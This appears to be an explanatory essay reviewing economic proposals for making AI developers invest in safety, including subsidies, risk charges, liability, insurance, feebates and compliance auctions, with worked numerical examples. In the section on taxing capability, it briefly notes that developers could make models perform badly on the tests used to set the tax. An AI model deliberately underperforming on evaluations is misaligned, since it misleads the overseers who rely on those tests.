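These findings come from computer searches rather than mathematical proofs, because Jensen and colleagues couldn't solve the model with algebra. For many combinations of inputs, a computer searched for choices that neither developer would want to change. Jensen and colleagues accepted a claim if it held in every combination they tested, and they call these claims "robust observations about the model's behavior". Developers in the model choose only once, can't enter or leave the competition, and buy only compute.

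### How many developers are there?

The number of developers may matter as much as which one gets the money. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises a company's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety delays AGI but lowers the chance that it kills everyone. In the model, when more companies split the same total resources, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

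They also find that giving every company more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. The extra resources make AGI safer if the number of companies is below a critical level, but more dangerous if it is above that level.

This turning point is also where the companies building AGI begin to expect a net loss from it. In a simplified illustration, AGI is worth $1 trillion to the winner, there is a 20% chance that it causes a catastrophe, and a catastrophe would cost each company $500 billion. With four equal companies, each expects to gain $200 billion from the prize and lose $100 billion from the possible catastrophe. With ten, each expects to gain only $80 billion and still lose $100 billion, so all of them would be better off if nobody built AGI. They break even at eight companies. That number would be lower if competition made AGI more dangerous, as it does in the paper's model.

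A company might stay in the race even then. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that a company would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win. Tan's bleak result about two rivals rests on the same reasoning. This reasoning could also explain why the heads of AI companies warn about the technology while building it, and why some ask for regulation that would bind their competitors too.

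Dziuda suggests combining support for developers with a limit on how many there are. A subsidy alone may attract new companies, which is the old objection to Coase's bargains. If enough of them entered, the industry would pass the critical number and the subsidy would start to do harm. A limit on entry would prevent this, but customers would probably pay more for AI.

The case for fewer developers isn't settled, however. In an earlier model, from *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), two rivals are the worst case, and adding more makes developers less reckless. Each developer decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make a developer more likely to win, and the developer with the loosest restrictions determines the chance of a catastrophe.

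In Polborn's example, the prize is worth a tenth of what a developer would lose in a catastrophe. If small advantages matter a great deal in the competition, his formula gives a 42% chance of catastrophe with two developers, 32% with five and 21% with ten. If advantages matter much less, the chances are 6.7%, 4.5% and 2.6%. With more rivals, a slightly more powerful system is less likely to beat them all, so a developer gains less by taking risks, but it would still lose just as much in a catastrophe.

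In Polborn's earlier model, restrictions cost nothing and the danger depends only on the least careful developer, so another equally careful company adds no danger. In the 2026 model, another company leaves each with less to spend, and they respond by giving up safety. Gan finds that races become more dangerous with more developers, even though each newcomer brings its own compute. The newer results seem more relevant to a funder because they account for the cost of safety work, but they don't show that consolidation is always safer.

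### A publicly funded developer

A government could fund its own developer that puts safety before speed, instead of subsidising a private company. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that such "cautious public entry" can improve welfare in some circumstances. According to UChicago Harris, the public project would offer a safer way to reach AGI and encourage private rivals to be more careful. The school adds that Switzerland is working on a similar model.

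Whether a careful newcomer reduces the risk again depends on who can cause a disaster. Suppose there are three private developers, each with a 10% chance of causing one, and a government adds a public developer with a 2% chance. If only the winner can cause a disaster and all four are equally likely to win, the risk falls from 10% to 8%. If each can cause a disaster independently, the risk rises from 27.1% to 28.6%, because the public developer adds its own risk without reducing the others'.

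These calculations leave out how the private developers would react. If they raced harder against the new competitor, and each one's chance of causing a disaster rose from 10% to 12.7%, the benefit in the winner-only case would disappear. If they instead became more careful, which Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think is possible, the public developer might reduce the risk in both cases.

The public developer would also have to stay cautious. In Polborn's earlier model, a developer that is more careful than the most reckless one gains by loosening its restrictions, because this improves its chance of winning without changing the risk. A public developer that wanted to win would therefore become as reckless as its rivals. To prevent this, a government could write the restrictions into the law that creates the project, but it would still have to resist changing the law if a foreign rival pulled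 ahead.

### Rewards for safe conduct, or penalties for unsafe conduct?

A funder could make support depend on how a developer behaves. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares rewards for safe developers with penalties for unsafe ones. In its model, developers race in pairs. A careful developer pays a small cost and works at normal speed. A careless one works faster but risks a disaster that would wipe out everything it has earned.

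Suppose careless developers are 1.5 times as fast and have a 60% chance of a disaster. The table gives one developer's average earnings per round of the race, leaving out small running costs and income. It sets the earnings of a careful developer that wins the whole prize at 1:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 0.5 | 0 |
| Developer is careless | 0.6 | 0.3 |

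A developer earns more by being careless, whether its rival is careful or careless, yet two careful developers each earn 0.5 and two careless ones only 0.3. Since developers in the model tend to copy whatever earns more, most of them become careless. At this speed, Han and colleagues find the same conflict whenever the chance of a disaster is between 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers choose to be careful without any help, and below 33%, everyone in the race does better by being careless.

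In the model, developers reward and penalize each other, which changes how fast the recipient can work. A careful developer might share staff or knowledge with another careful one, or report a careless one to the authorities. Either action also slows the developer that takes it.

Penalties usually work better than rewards when the risk is in the middle range. They can reduce carelessness even if they slow the developer that imposes them as much as the one they punish. Rewards help only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. They also allow free riding, because a developer that behaves safely can collect rewards from others without giving any. Rewards did better than penalties only when they slowed the giver considerably and sped up the recipient by much more.

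When the risk is low, effective penalties can do harm by slowing developers whose speed benefits everyone in the race. Rewards didn't have this drawback, so Han and colleagues recommend rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology will be, and penalties when it is clearly dangerous.

That advice may be too lenient on careless developers. In the model, a disaster hurts only the developer that took the risk. If it also hurt the public, carelessness would be harmful at risks well below 33%, and the penalties that look excessive might be justified.

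The closest government equivalent to these rewards is a compute subsidy that a developer keeps only while it meets safety conditions. Unlike an ordinary safety grant, it would let a careful developer catch up with careless rivals. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts in which a developer commits to a level of safety in return for cheaper compute. Government funding would also avoid the free riding among developers, but taxpayers would have to pay for it, as with the subsidies in Tsoy's model.

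If developers copy one another, rewarding a few influential ones might be enough. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulated the same kind of race in networks where a few participants had many more connections than the rest. Unsafe development was much less common than in networks where everyone had similar connections, and the paper suggests that intervening with a minority could influence the whole population. But the simulations had at least 100 participants. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so it is less clear that rewarding a few would influence many others.

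### What to find out before choosing a recipient

A funder would need to know what the recipient was going to spend on safety anyway. One year's budget isn't enough to estimate this, because safety spending may already be growing. If developers reported how they divide their compute, as Anthropic has proposed, a funder could compare the share a recipient uses for safety before and after a grant, and compare it with the shares at developers that received no grant. A developer that won't share these figures is a poor candidate for a large general subsidy, even if its concern about safety is sincere.

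Researchers could also measure how safety responds to compute by applying the same safety method to models of several sizes, with different amounts of compute, and checking whether stronger models need a growing share of compute. If they do, a general compute subsidy becomes harder to justify. But a test of whether models refuse harmful requests might be very weak evidence of whether they would escape human control, so the funder would have to know which danger the test measures.

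The funder should decide which danger it is paying to prevent before it compares developers. If it is mainly worried about criminals misusing models, a careless developer far behind the leaders may be a good recipient, because its models can still do harm and its risks may be the cheapest to reduce. If it is mainly worried that the first company to build AGI will lose control of it, the leader is a more natural recipient. Even then, the funder has to consider how other developers will react, because a grant that makes the leader safer could be a mistake if it leads two rivals to skip their tests.

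A funder may be able to learn some of this cheaply by offering to pay half the cost of one specific safety project at several developers, then seeing who accepts and what they do with the money they save. Before offering billions, a funder should at least know whether developers do more safety work when somebody else pays for part of it, and a small trial could show that. It wouldn't show how rivals react to a subsidy large enough to determine who wins the race.

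## Would charging for risk work better than paying for safety?

A government that doesn't want to pay developers for safety could charge them for risk instead. Pigou allowed for both, and either can give a developer the same incentive to take on one more safety project.

Take the earlier $10 million project, which lowers the chance of an accident from 0.3% to 0.2% and so saves the developer $5 million and outsiders $45 million on average. The government could charge the developer $45 million for every 0.1 percentage points of risk, or pay it $45 million for every 0.1 points by which it gets below 0.3%. The developer's position in millions of dollars, including its own share of the expected damage, would be:

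| | Without the project | With the project | Gain from the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | −150 | −110 | 40 |
| Subsidy | −15 | +25 | 40 |

The developer gains $40 million by going ahead in both cases, so it goes ahead.

### Who pays, and who enters

After completing the project, the developer pays the government $90 million under the charge and receives $45 million under the subsidy. The difference is a transfer, but it changes how much the government must raise from other taxes. At the earlier tax cost of 30 cents per dollar, funding the subsidy costs society $13.5 million, while using revenue from the charge to replace other taxes could save $27 million. The charge could therefore leave society $40.5 million better off than the subsidy would, about as much as society gains from the project.

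Charging for risk also discourages companies from entering the market, while paying for safety encourages them to enter. Suppose a newcomer would earn $60 million after paying for the project and its own share of any damage, but would expose outsiders to $90 million of expected harm. A charge equal to that harm would turn its profit into a $30 million loss, so it would stay out. A $45 million safety subsidy would instead raise its profit to $105 million. Even a newcomer that expected to lose $30 million on its product would enter to collect the subsidy.

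But a charge can keep out too many developers. If the newcomer's customers would gain $50 million more than they paid, its entry would make society $20 million better off, but the charge would still make entry unprofitable.

A subsidy also requires a starting point from which to measure the reduction in risk, and developers have a reason to exaggerate it. A developer whose risk started at 0.3% would be paid more if the government believed it had started at 0.5%. A charge avoids this problem because it depends only on the risk that remains.

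### What would the government tax?

In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) survey taxes on profits, AI services and specific AI activities. They point out that a tax can have purposes other than correcting harm, such as compensating people who lose out or paying for regulators. A tax that suits one purpose may do nothing for another. For example, if a 20% profits tax let the developer deduct its safety costs, its loss on the unsubsidised project would shrink from $5 million to $4 million, and it would still turn the project down.

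Computing power would be fairly easy to tax, because invoices record purchases of chips and electricity. But two developers with the same chips would pay the same tax, even if one were far more careless. The tax would also apply to computing used for safety tests. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, a computing tax can raise or lower risk, depending on how much harder safety becomes as models improve. Developers could also move their computing abroad, which economists call leakage.

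A tax on capability would target the danger more directly, since a model that can't design a weapon won't help anyone build one. However, it would give developers a reason to make their models do badly on the tests used to set the tax, and it would discourage useful abilities along with dangerous ones.

Taxing the risk itself would be best, because developers could then lower their bills by any method that reduced it. But someone has to estimate the risk. If the tax were $45 million for each 0.1 percentage points, and a developer could persuade the assessor to lower the estimate by that much by spending $5 million on consultants, the consultants would be a better investment than the safety project.

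The risk may also get harder to estimate. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that AI keeps getting cheaper to use, while checking its work still takes scarce human time. Companies then profit from deploying systems that nobody has properly checked, and other people bear much of the risk. Checking AI with AI may only create false confidence if both systems have the same blind spots. Catalini and colleagues want liability rules that make companies bear extreme losses. Nobody would then need to estimate the risk beforehand, but courts would still need people who could work out what went wrong and whose system caused it.

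### When the developer doesn't believe in the risk

A government could wait and charge the developer for any harm that happens. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) find that this works if the developer and society agree about the risk, but fails if the developer is more optimistic than society.

Suppose customers will pay $10 billion for a product, which is exactly what it is worth to them. Society expects the product to do $15 billion of harm to outsiders, but the developer expects only $5 billion. The developer releases it because it expects to keep $5 billion after paying for the harm, while society expects to lose $5 billion. The developer honestly believes its lower estimate.

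There is some reason to expect this kind of optimism. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) compares the AI race to an auction, in which the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. The developer that builds the most powerful systems fastest may likewise be the one that most underestimates the danger.

A charge on expected harm, using the regulator's estimate of $15 billion, would stop this release. The difficulty comes earlier, when the developer can first test the product on a limited number of people. In the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, the chance that a test reveals how dangerous the product is equals

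(m / κ)^α

where m is the number of testers, κ is the number that would settle the matter for certain, and α is less than 1. Each extra tester therefore adds less information than the last. The best number of testers is

m = κ × (α × G / (c × κ))^(1 / (1 − α))

where G is the value of the information and c is the expected net cost of each tester, including harm to outsiders. This holds as long as the result is no more than κ.

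G depends on beliefs. An optimistic developer expects good results followed by a profitable release, so it puts a higher value on the test. In the following example, a million testers would settle the matter and α is 0.5. Society values the information at $100 million, while the optimistic developer values it at $150 million. The table shows how many testers each kind of developer would choose if a charge brought its cost per tester to $100 or $150:

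| | $100 per tester | $150 per tester |
|---|---|---|
| Developer that shares society's view | 250,000 | 111,000 |
| Optimistic developer | 562,500 | 250,000 |

The right number is 250,000, but no single charge leads both developers to choose it. The regulator can't solve this by asking the developers what they believe, because a developer could pay less by claiming to be pessimistic.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage rule instead. If the regulator is confident enough that a product is safe, the developer can release it to everyone. Otherwise the developer must first test it on a limited number of people, in this case at most 250,000. Without a charge, both developers would like to test on more people than that, so both test on 250,000 whatever they believe. The regulator then uses the results to decide whether to approve a full release or order the developer to withdraw the product.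 Financial regulators already run limited trials of this kind. Anthropic did something similar voluntarily in April 2026, when it gave a restricted group access to its Claude Mythos model before any wider release.

The case against taxes applies only to an ordinary charge at one rate per user. In the second stage of the model, a tax works because the regulator can set it at zero for a safe product and take all the revenue from a dangerous one. A tax could also set the size of the test if it confiscated the revenue of any developer that chose the wrong size, though this would effectively be a limit on size.

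The two-stage rule also depends on the accuracy of the regulator's beliefs, because the model defines what is best for society by those beliefs. If the regulator is too fearful, it will block useful products. The model has only one developer, so it leaves out the pressure of a race, and it assumes that a developer can withdraw a product after a bad test. If thieves have copied the product by then, or the test itself causes the disaster, the second stage comes too late. When a release can't be reversed, the rule has a single stage, in which the regulator allows the release only if the expected benefits exceed the expected harm.

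### One-tenth of the loss

Another weakness of charging for actual harm is that the developer may not have the money. A developer worth $100 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can lose at most a tenth of that amount. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, meaning it could not pay all that a court might award. Victims would probably get much less than $100 billion, because much of an AI company's value lies in its staff and reputation, and it could lose both after a disaster.

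A safety project that would lower the chance of this accident by 0.01 percentage points is worth $100 million to society but at most $10 million to the developer. If the developer also thinks the project would reduce the risk by only a third as much as society estimates, it will spend no more than about $3.3 million.

Developers have even less reason to fund projects that limit the damage. An emergency system that would cut the loss from $1 trillion to $500 billion is worth nothing to a developer that would go bankrupt either way. Higher damages wouldn't help, since the developer would have nothing left to pay them with.

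Bankruptcy makes precautions slightly cheaper, because a developer bankrupted by an accident would have lost the money it spent on them anyway. If the chance of an accident is one in a thousand, the discount is only about 0.1%.

In an appendix, Guerreiro and colleagues find that when developers can't pay more than they earn from sales, charges for actual harm fail even if everyone agrees about the risk. Their two-stage rule still works because it doesn't depend on the developer's ability to pay.

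The largest companies could pay for smaller disasters. Trout considered a $20 billion liability and concluded that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could pay it, but that many AI startups might go bankrupt. His figures are from 2025, when investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion. It is now valued at more than $1 trillion, so it looks much better able to pay.

Trout had argued in earlier work that this was the industry's main problem, and he was surprised to change his mind. He doubts that OpenAI's Sam Altman or xAI's Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents, because he thinks they would still want to win the race.

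### When does an insurer reduce risk?

Insurance turns a possible future loss into an annual premium. The insurer sets the premium and loses money if it underestimates the risk, so the developer's own optimism matters less.

Suppose a startup with $2 billion of assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $20 billion of damage. Full insurance would cost at least $200 million a year. If the startup halved the risk and the insurer noticed, the startup would save $100 million a year. Without insurance, it has only $2 billion to lose, so the same improvement would be worth $10 million a year. But the startup has no reason to spend $200 million a year on insurance that mainly protects other people, so the government would have to require the insurance.

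Insurance can also make accidents more likely, because a company that no longer pays for its accidents has less reason to prevent them. Economists call this moral hazard. An insurer therefore has to encourage safety as well as cover losses. It can inspect the company, refuse cover unless the company takes certain precautions, charge careful customers less, and make customers pay part of any claim.

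Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, reviews how well insurance has worked in other industries. It appears to have reduced serious pollution accidents such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, but it sometimes made small, frequent pollution worse. Some cyber insurers have helped their customers hide evidence, because that can be a cheaper way to avoid paying claims than preventing attacks.

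He finds that insurers make more effort when a few customers have very large policies, because one accident could cost them a very large amount. With smaller policies, they tend to wait and learn from the claims. Specialist insurers also do better. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers who inspect power plants and help set each plant's premium. It has a monopoly on some of the legally required cover, so it can make a plant safer without worrying that a rival will then take the customer. Clear rules that make companies pay even when they weren't negligent also help, because they leave less to dispute.

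Existing insurance policies almost always exclude the failure of critical infrastructure and other catastrophes. Trout proposes that governments make a few frontier developers insure against specific catastrophes for about $2 billion or more each. Developers couldn't use subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, since these would do little to restrain it. He expects ordinary insurers to refuse policies much above $500 million, so governments would encourage developers to set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If developers didn't, governments could force insurance companies to share the risk.

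Insurers told him they might charge 6–10% of the amount covered, even for smaller policies. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year. That would be a fair price if the insurer had a 10% chance each year of paying out the full amount. If the true chance is much lower, most of the premium pays for the insurer's uncertainty, and a developer can't reduce that part just by being careful.

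Schwarcz and Wolff, two critics whom Trout cites, doubt that insurers can tell which AI companies are riskier. Trout replies that insurers can still require particular safeguards and charge more to companies that operate on a larger scale. But a premium based on scale, much like a tax on computing power, encourages developers to stay smaller without encouraging them to be more careful.

A mutual insurer could borrow engineers from its members and would probably judge the risks better. However, it would aim for what is best for the industry, counting harm to the public only to the extent that courts made its members pay for it.

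Insurers have done reasonably well with dangers they knew about but couldn't measure precisely, such as nuclear accidents. They did badly with dangers they hadn't thought of, including the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the business closures during Covid-19. Their funds are also limited, and Trout estimates that one company can insure at most about $20 billion. If the $100 billion developer bought that much, it would face 12% of the trillion-dollar loss instead of 10%.

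### Can buyers and investors do the job?

Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) argue in *AI Governance through Markets* that auditors, large customers and investors, as well as insurers, could push developers towards safety. A customer could refuse to buy a model that didn't meet a safety standard, and an investor could check for dangers before funding a developer. Both would need information about the risks, so Tomei and colleagues want developers to disclose them in a standard form and auditors to verify the disclosures.

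They describe an investment's value as

expected return − λ × σ

where σ measures how much the return could vary and λ is how strongly the investor dislikes risk. Suppose λ is 0.5. A product with an expected return of $10 billion and a σ of $2 billion is worth $9 billion. A riskier one with an expected return of $11 billion and a σ of $6 billion is worth only $8 billion. Better information about risk would therefore steer money towards the safer product.

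Charging for risk can work without a new law, and many companies would welcome it, because they hesitate to adopt AI when they don't know how it might fail. Tomei and colleagues report that, to keep sales up, some suppliers already promise to cover their customers' legal losses without limit. The researchers also cite commercial property owners who replaced their roofs and made other improvements after insurance premiums rose.

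But the owners were protecting their own buildings. In the formula, the expected return is the investor's, so harm to strangers counts only if the company has to pay for it. Tomei and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that markets alone can protect the public. Disclosure could even attract investors to a dangerous developer if it showed that others would bear most of the losses.

They also admit that AI is hard to insure. Outsiders can't easily see how a model works, the law is unsettled, and many companies rely on the same few models. A single fault could produce claims from banks and hospitals at once, whereas insurers normally count on most customers not having accidents at the same time. One possible answer is a catastrophe bond, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. These bonds bring in more capital, but the payout may not match the actual losses.

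### Which harms can money reach?

The usefulness of each method depends mostly on how large the harm is and whether anyone can trace it:

| Harm | Liability | Insurance | Charge in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent errors that hurt customers | Adds some pressure to what customers already apply | Spreads losses but may do little for safety | Rarely worth the trouble |
| $5 billion accident that hurts outsiders | Works if the developer is rich and victims can prove the cause | Most promising, if the law requires large policies | Works if someone can estimate the risk |
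| $1 trillion accident | Covers a tenth, for a $100 billion developer | Adds about $20 billion | Could cover the full expected harm, but the estimate is very uncertain |
| Small harms spread over millions of people | Too little at stake for each to sue | Follows liability, so also weak | Possible if the total is measurable |
| Human extinction | None | None | The only one that can apply |

Developers can't be made to pay for extinction after it happens, because nobody would be left to pay or to collect. Even the threat of an unlimited fine would therefore give them no extra reason for caution, so any payment has to come before the disaster. Trout suggests that the government could charge developers a premium for risks that no private insurer can cover, and spend the money on safety. As he says, this would really be a Pigouvian charge. He also argues that reducing smaller catastrophes should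 reduce the risk of extinction to the extent that they have the same causes, so ordinary insurance might help indirectly.

Setting the premium would be extremely difficult because no accident record exists from which to estimate the chance of extinction. At the earlier value of $10 million per life, the premium for a 0.01% chance would be about $340 billion for the United States alone, which is more than 20 times Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 and would shut a developer down. For a one-in-a-million chance, the premium would be $3.4 billion, which a large developer could pay as an ordinary business expense. The choice of estimate would therefore largely decide whether the charge amounted to a ban.

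## Can money be shifted from less safe developers to safer ones?

A feebate charges developers below a safety benchmark and pays the money to those above it. The government therefore doesn't raise money, as it would with a charge for risk, or spend it, as it would with a safety subsidy. Some governments have used feebates for cars, charging buyers of polluting models to fund discounts on clean ones. Nobody appears to have tried one on AI developers.

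### How a feebate would work

An auditor gives each developer a safety score out of 100. Each developer then receives

payment = t × (its own score − the average score)

where t is the price of a point. A developer with a negative result pays that amount. The gaps between a set of scores and their average always add up to zero, so the payments do too.

A developer that improves also raises the average it is measured against. With n developers, an extra point raises the average by 1/n of a point, so the developer earns only t(1 − 1/n), which is two-thirds of t with three developers and half of t with two. If the government sets t equal to the harm that a point prevents, the incentive will be too weak.

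The government can fix this by comparing each developer with the average of the others. A developer can't raise its own benchmark under this rule, so an extra point earns the full t. The payments still balance because the others lose, in equal shares, whatever one developer gains by improving.

Here are the payments, in millions of dollars, for three developers when t is $10 million:

| | Score | Compared with the average of all three | Compared with the average of the other two |
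|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 80 | +200 | +300 |
| Developer B | 65 | +50 | +75 |
| Developer C | 35 | −250 | −375 |
| Total | | 0 | 0 |

If developer A could raise its score by a point for $8 million, it would not do so under the first rule, which pays about $6.7 million for the point, but it would under the second, which pays $10 million.

A developer with an average score pays nothing under a feebate, so the scheme neither deters nor subsidizes a typical newcomer. But if all developers were equally reckless, none would pay anything. Each would still gain by improving, though the scheme wouldn't make it more expensive to operate in a dangerous industry.

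Size also matters, since a point means more at a developer with 500 million users than at one with 5 million. The government could multiply each payment by the developer's size and give large developers more weight in the average. But a developer that made up 80% of the industry would then make up 80% of the average it was compared with, so it would earn only 20% of the full reward for improving. Leaving it out of that average would restore the full reward, but the payments would no longer balance.

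A feebate also discourages developers from sharing safety research. If A published a method that raised both rivals' scores by two points, A's payment would fall by $20 million.

### Rewarding the safer of two models

In *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Bornstein, Che and colleagues, mainly at the University of Maryland, propose that a regulator set a minimum level of compliance, which could cover safety, privacy or fairness, and bar any model below it. The regulator would then pair the remaining models at random and give the more compliant one in each pair a premium, such as a tax credit or faster approval.

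This is an all-pay auction, but the losers' spending isn't necessarily wasted, because it also buys safety.

Bornstein and colleagues first prove that a minimum standard alone leads developers to spend just enough to meet it. With the premium, a developer's best choice is to spend

p + v × F(v) − (the area under F from 0 to v)

where p is the cost of meeting the minimum, v is what the premium is worth to the developer, and F(v) is the share of participants to whom it is worth less than v. The result is always more than p.

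If the premium is equally likely to be worth any amount from nothing to $100 million, a developer that values it at $20 million spends an extra $2 million, one that values it at $60 million spends an extra $18 million, and one that values it at $100 million spends an extra $50 million. On average, two competing developers together spend an extra $33 million, and the winner values the premium at $67 million.

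In 100,000 simulated contests, developers did worse if they spent more or less than the formula recommends. Bornstein and colleagues calculate that participation rises by about 15% and spending on compliance by about 20%, compared with a minimum standard alone. The increase in spending depends on how demanding the standard is. In the version where developers' values are evenly spread, the calculated increase is about 19% if meeting the standard costs a quarter of the most any developer could gain, and 12% if it costs half.

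These predictions are about spending, so AI becomes safer only if the money buys safety. To test that assumption, the researchers trained image classifiers to recognise people's gender. When they raised the share of training pictures showing a racial minority from 5% to 50%, a measure of how much error rates differed between racial groups fell from 22.6 to 9.4. They knew which data to buy in that case, but it is much less clear what a developer should buy to stop a powerful system from escaping human control.

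Higher participation may not be good for safety either. Developers can't release a model without entering the auction, so more participation means more developers on the market. If any one developer can cause a disaster, each newcomer adds to the risk.

Random pairing is unfair when it matches the two best models, because one of them gets nothing while a worse model in another pair wins. The regulator could instead pay developers by rank, with the middle one getting half the premium. That seems better suited to an industry with only a few frontier developers, where the random pairing would strongly affect who gets paid.

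In this proposal the regulator pays the premium, so no money moves from less safe developers to safer ones. The regulator could instead make the loser of each pair pay the winner $25 million. Winning would still be worth $50 million more than losing, and taxpayers would pay nothing. But the auction would no longer attract extra participants, because the average developer would gain nothing from the payments.

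The size of the reward also matters. Bornstein and colleagues give the example of a $10,000 tax credit, which is negligible to a frontier developer. Faster approval could be worth far more, since a racing developer in Gan's model loses a lot from a month's delay.

The University of Maryland's *Harnessing Market Forces* (2025) lists two things the scheme still needs: a regulator to run it and an agreed way to measure how safe a model is.

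### A fee for working together

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes charging developers when they cooperate and spending the money on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. It builds on Tan's model, in which rivals may deploy AGI even though they expect to be worse off for doing so. A voluntary matchmaker would find pairs of developers that could usefully share computing power, data or discoveries, and would charge a fee for each deal. Developers rarely arrange such deals themselves, because it is hard to find a good match and draw up a contract without giving away secrets.

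Without the fee, these deals would make the race more dangerous. Developers would be ready to deploy sooner, leaving less time for safety research. Kapelko sets the fee equal to the expected damage from the lost time:

fee = λ × e^(−λτ) × D × 2(k − 1) / μ

Here τ is the number of years of safety research before deployment, λ is how quickly that research makes AI safe, and D is the damage from a catastrophe. The deal multiplies the partners' value by k, and μ is the yearly rate at which their value was already growing.

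For example, suppose λ is 0.1, τ is five years, μ is 20% and D is $2 trillion. A deal that adds 1% to the partners' value brings each one's deployment forward by about 18 days, and the formula adds the two together. The fee comes to about $12 billion.

The partners gain 1% of their combined value, so they will pay this fee only if that value is more than about $1.2 trillion. A more productive deal wouldn't change this threshold, because the fee rises in proportion to the gain. If a catastrophe would cost $20 trillion, the partners would have to be worth about $12 trillion for the deal to be worth the fee. Kapelko assumes that large developers gain far more from a deal than they pay, but under this formula the fund may receive the least money when AI is most dangerous.

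Kapelko proves that if enough deals go ahead, alignment research eventually makes AI safe enough that developers no longer deploy at an expected loss. When safety research starts out slowly, doubling the number of deals shortens the time this takes by only about 30%. A developer might deploy before then, so the matchmaker has to start work well before anyone is close to AGI.

The proof also requires the fund not to pay for research that makes AI more capable. If too much of the money goes to such research, extra deals speed up the race more than they speed up safety, and Kapelko accepts that the scheme is then worse than doing nothing. In a stricter version of the calculation, even a small share of such spending makes the scheme fail if the fund grows large enough. The matchmaker would therefore have to check every grant for its effect on capabilities, and there is no agreed way to do that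 for some kinds of alignment research.

Developers that met through the matchmaker could also arrange their next deal privately to avoid the fee. Kapelko expects the threat of exclusion from future deals to deter them, because they have so few other partners to choose from.

Even if all this works, the fee moves money from developers to researchers, and the partners split it equally regardless of how safe each one is.

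### Trading allowances for computing power

In a market for pollution permits, dirty factories pay clean ones without a government setting the price. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose something similar for the energy that companies use to run AI models for customers. Each company would receive free allowances according to the formula

allowances = amount of computing × benchmark × adjustment

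where the benchmark is the energy that a reasonably efficient company needs for each unit of computing. The adjustment lets the government favour clean electricity or penalize past violations.

If two companies each do 100 units of computing and the benchmark is one allowance per unit, each receives 100 allowances. The efficient company needs only 90 and the inefficient one needs 110, so the efficient company sells its spare ten to the other. At $1 million per allowance, the inefficient company pays the efficient one $10 million.

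Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies use less computing under this system, because they must either buy an allowance for each extra unit or give up the chance to sell one. In the simplest case of their model, computing falls by 29% if an allowance costs as much as running the chips, and by about 5% if it costs a tenth as much.

This proof treats the number of free allowances as fixed, but under the paper's formula, a company that does more computing receives more allowances later. That weakens the incentive to cut back, and a company that beats the benchmark could even profit by computing more.

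The proposal aims to reduce emissions and help small companies compete, and the payments don't depend on safety. A reckless developer with efficient chips would collect money from a careful one with older chips. A developer that used extra computing to check its models' answers would need allowances for that too. Training is exempt because Bornstein and Bedi think a cap on it would harm research. Developers could therefore use any chips they freed to train stronger models.

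A government could instead issue risk allowances and let safer developers sell their surplus to more dangerous ones. This would be a feebate in which the market sets t. Someone would still have to estimate the risk, because it can't be metered like electricity.

### Paying for one another's disasters

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes making developers cover damages that one of them can't pay. The idea comes from the funds American insurers use to cover claims against a failed insurer. Riskier developers would pay a larger share.

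If developer A is worth $100 billion and causes $300 billion of damage, $200 billion is left for developers B and C to pay. If B is three times as risky as C, B owes $150 billion and C owes $50 billion. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of this happening each year, their expected costs are $150 million and $50 million a year. Halving A's risk would save them $100 million a year between them, so it would be worth spending up to that amount on inspecting A or giving it better safety tools. Under a feebate, by contrast, they would lose money by helping A.

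After a disaster, however, careful developers would pay for a careless one's mistakes, which is the opposite of the intended transfer. The scheme therefore has to work beforehand, through the pressure developers put on one another. It hardly changes the careless developer's incentives if that developer would lose everything in a disaster anyway.

Moral hazard could make those incentives worse if the other developers paid too early. Friedman would normally make them pay only after the developer responsible had run out of money. He allows exceptions, such as when a developer is close to a major safety breakthrough and its bankruptcy would do more harm. That developer might then have to repay the others over time.

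He suggests estimating how risky each developer is from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. This would reward developers for shrinking but not for taking more care, as an insurance premium based on scale would. A reliable safety score would give them a better incentive.

Shared liability also depends on ordinary liability law, because there will be few unpaid damages to share if courts rarely hold developers responsible for disasters. The industry's funds are limited too. Developers could probably pay for a disaster on the scale of Hurricane Katrina, which caused about $125 billion of damage, but hardly for one on the scale of Covid-19, which Friedman reports cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion.

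### Who keeps the score?

A feebate puts a price on every point, so whoever awards the points has great power over the industry. Governments often lack the technical knowledge to award them well, and developers have a financial interest in the result.

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, suggest that governments license private regulators and require companies to buy their services. Clark works for Anthropic, which would be one of the customers. The government would set the regulators' goals, such as a low accident rate for self-driving cars. The regulators would compete to find the best way to meet them, and the government would check their results and could refuse a licence to those that failed. Elected governments would keep control of decisions about values, while the private regulators would have a reason to invest in better inspection methods.

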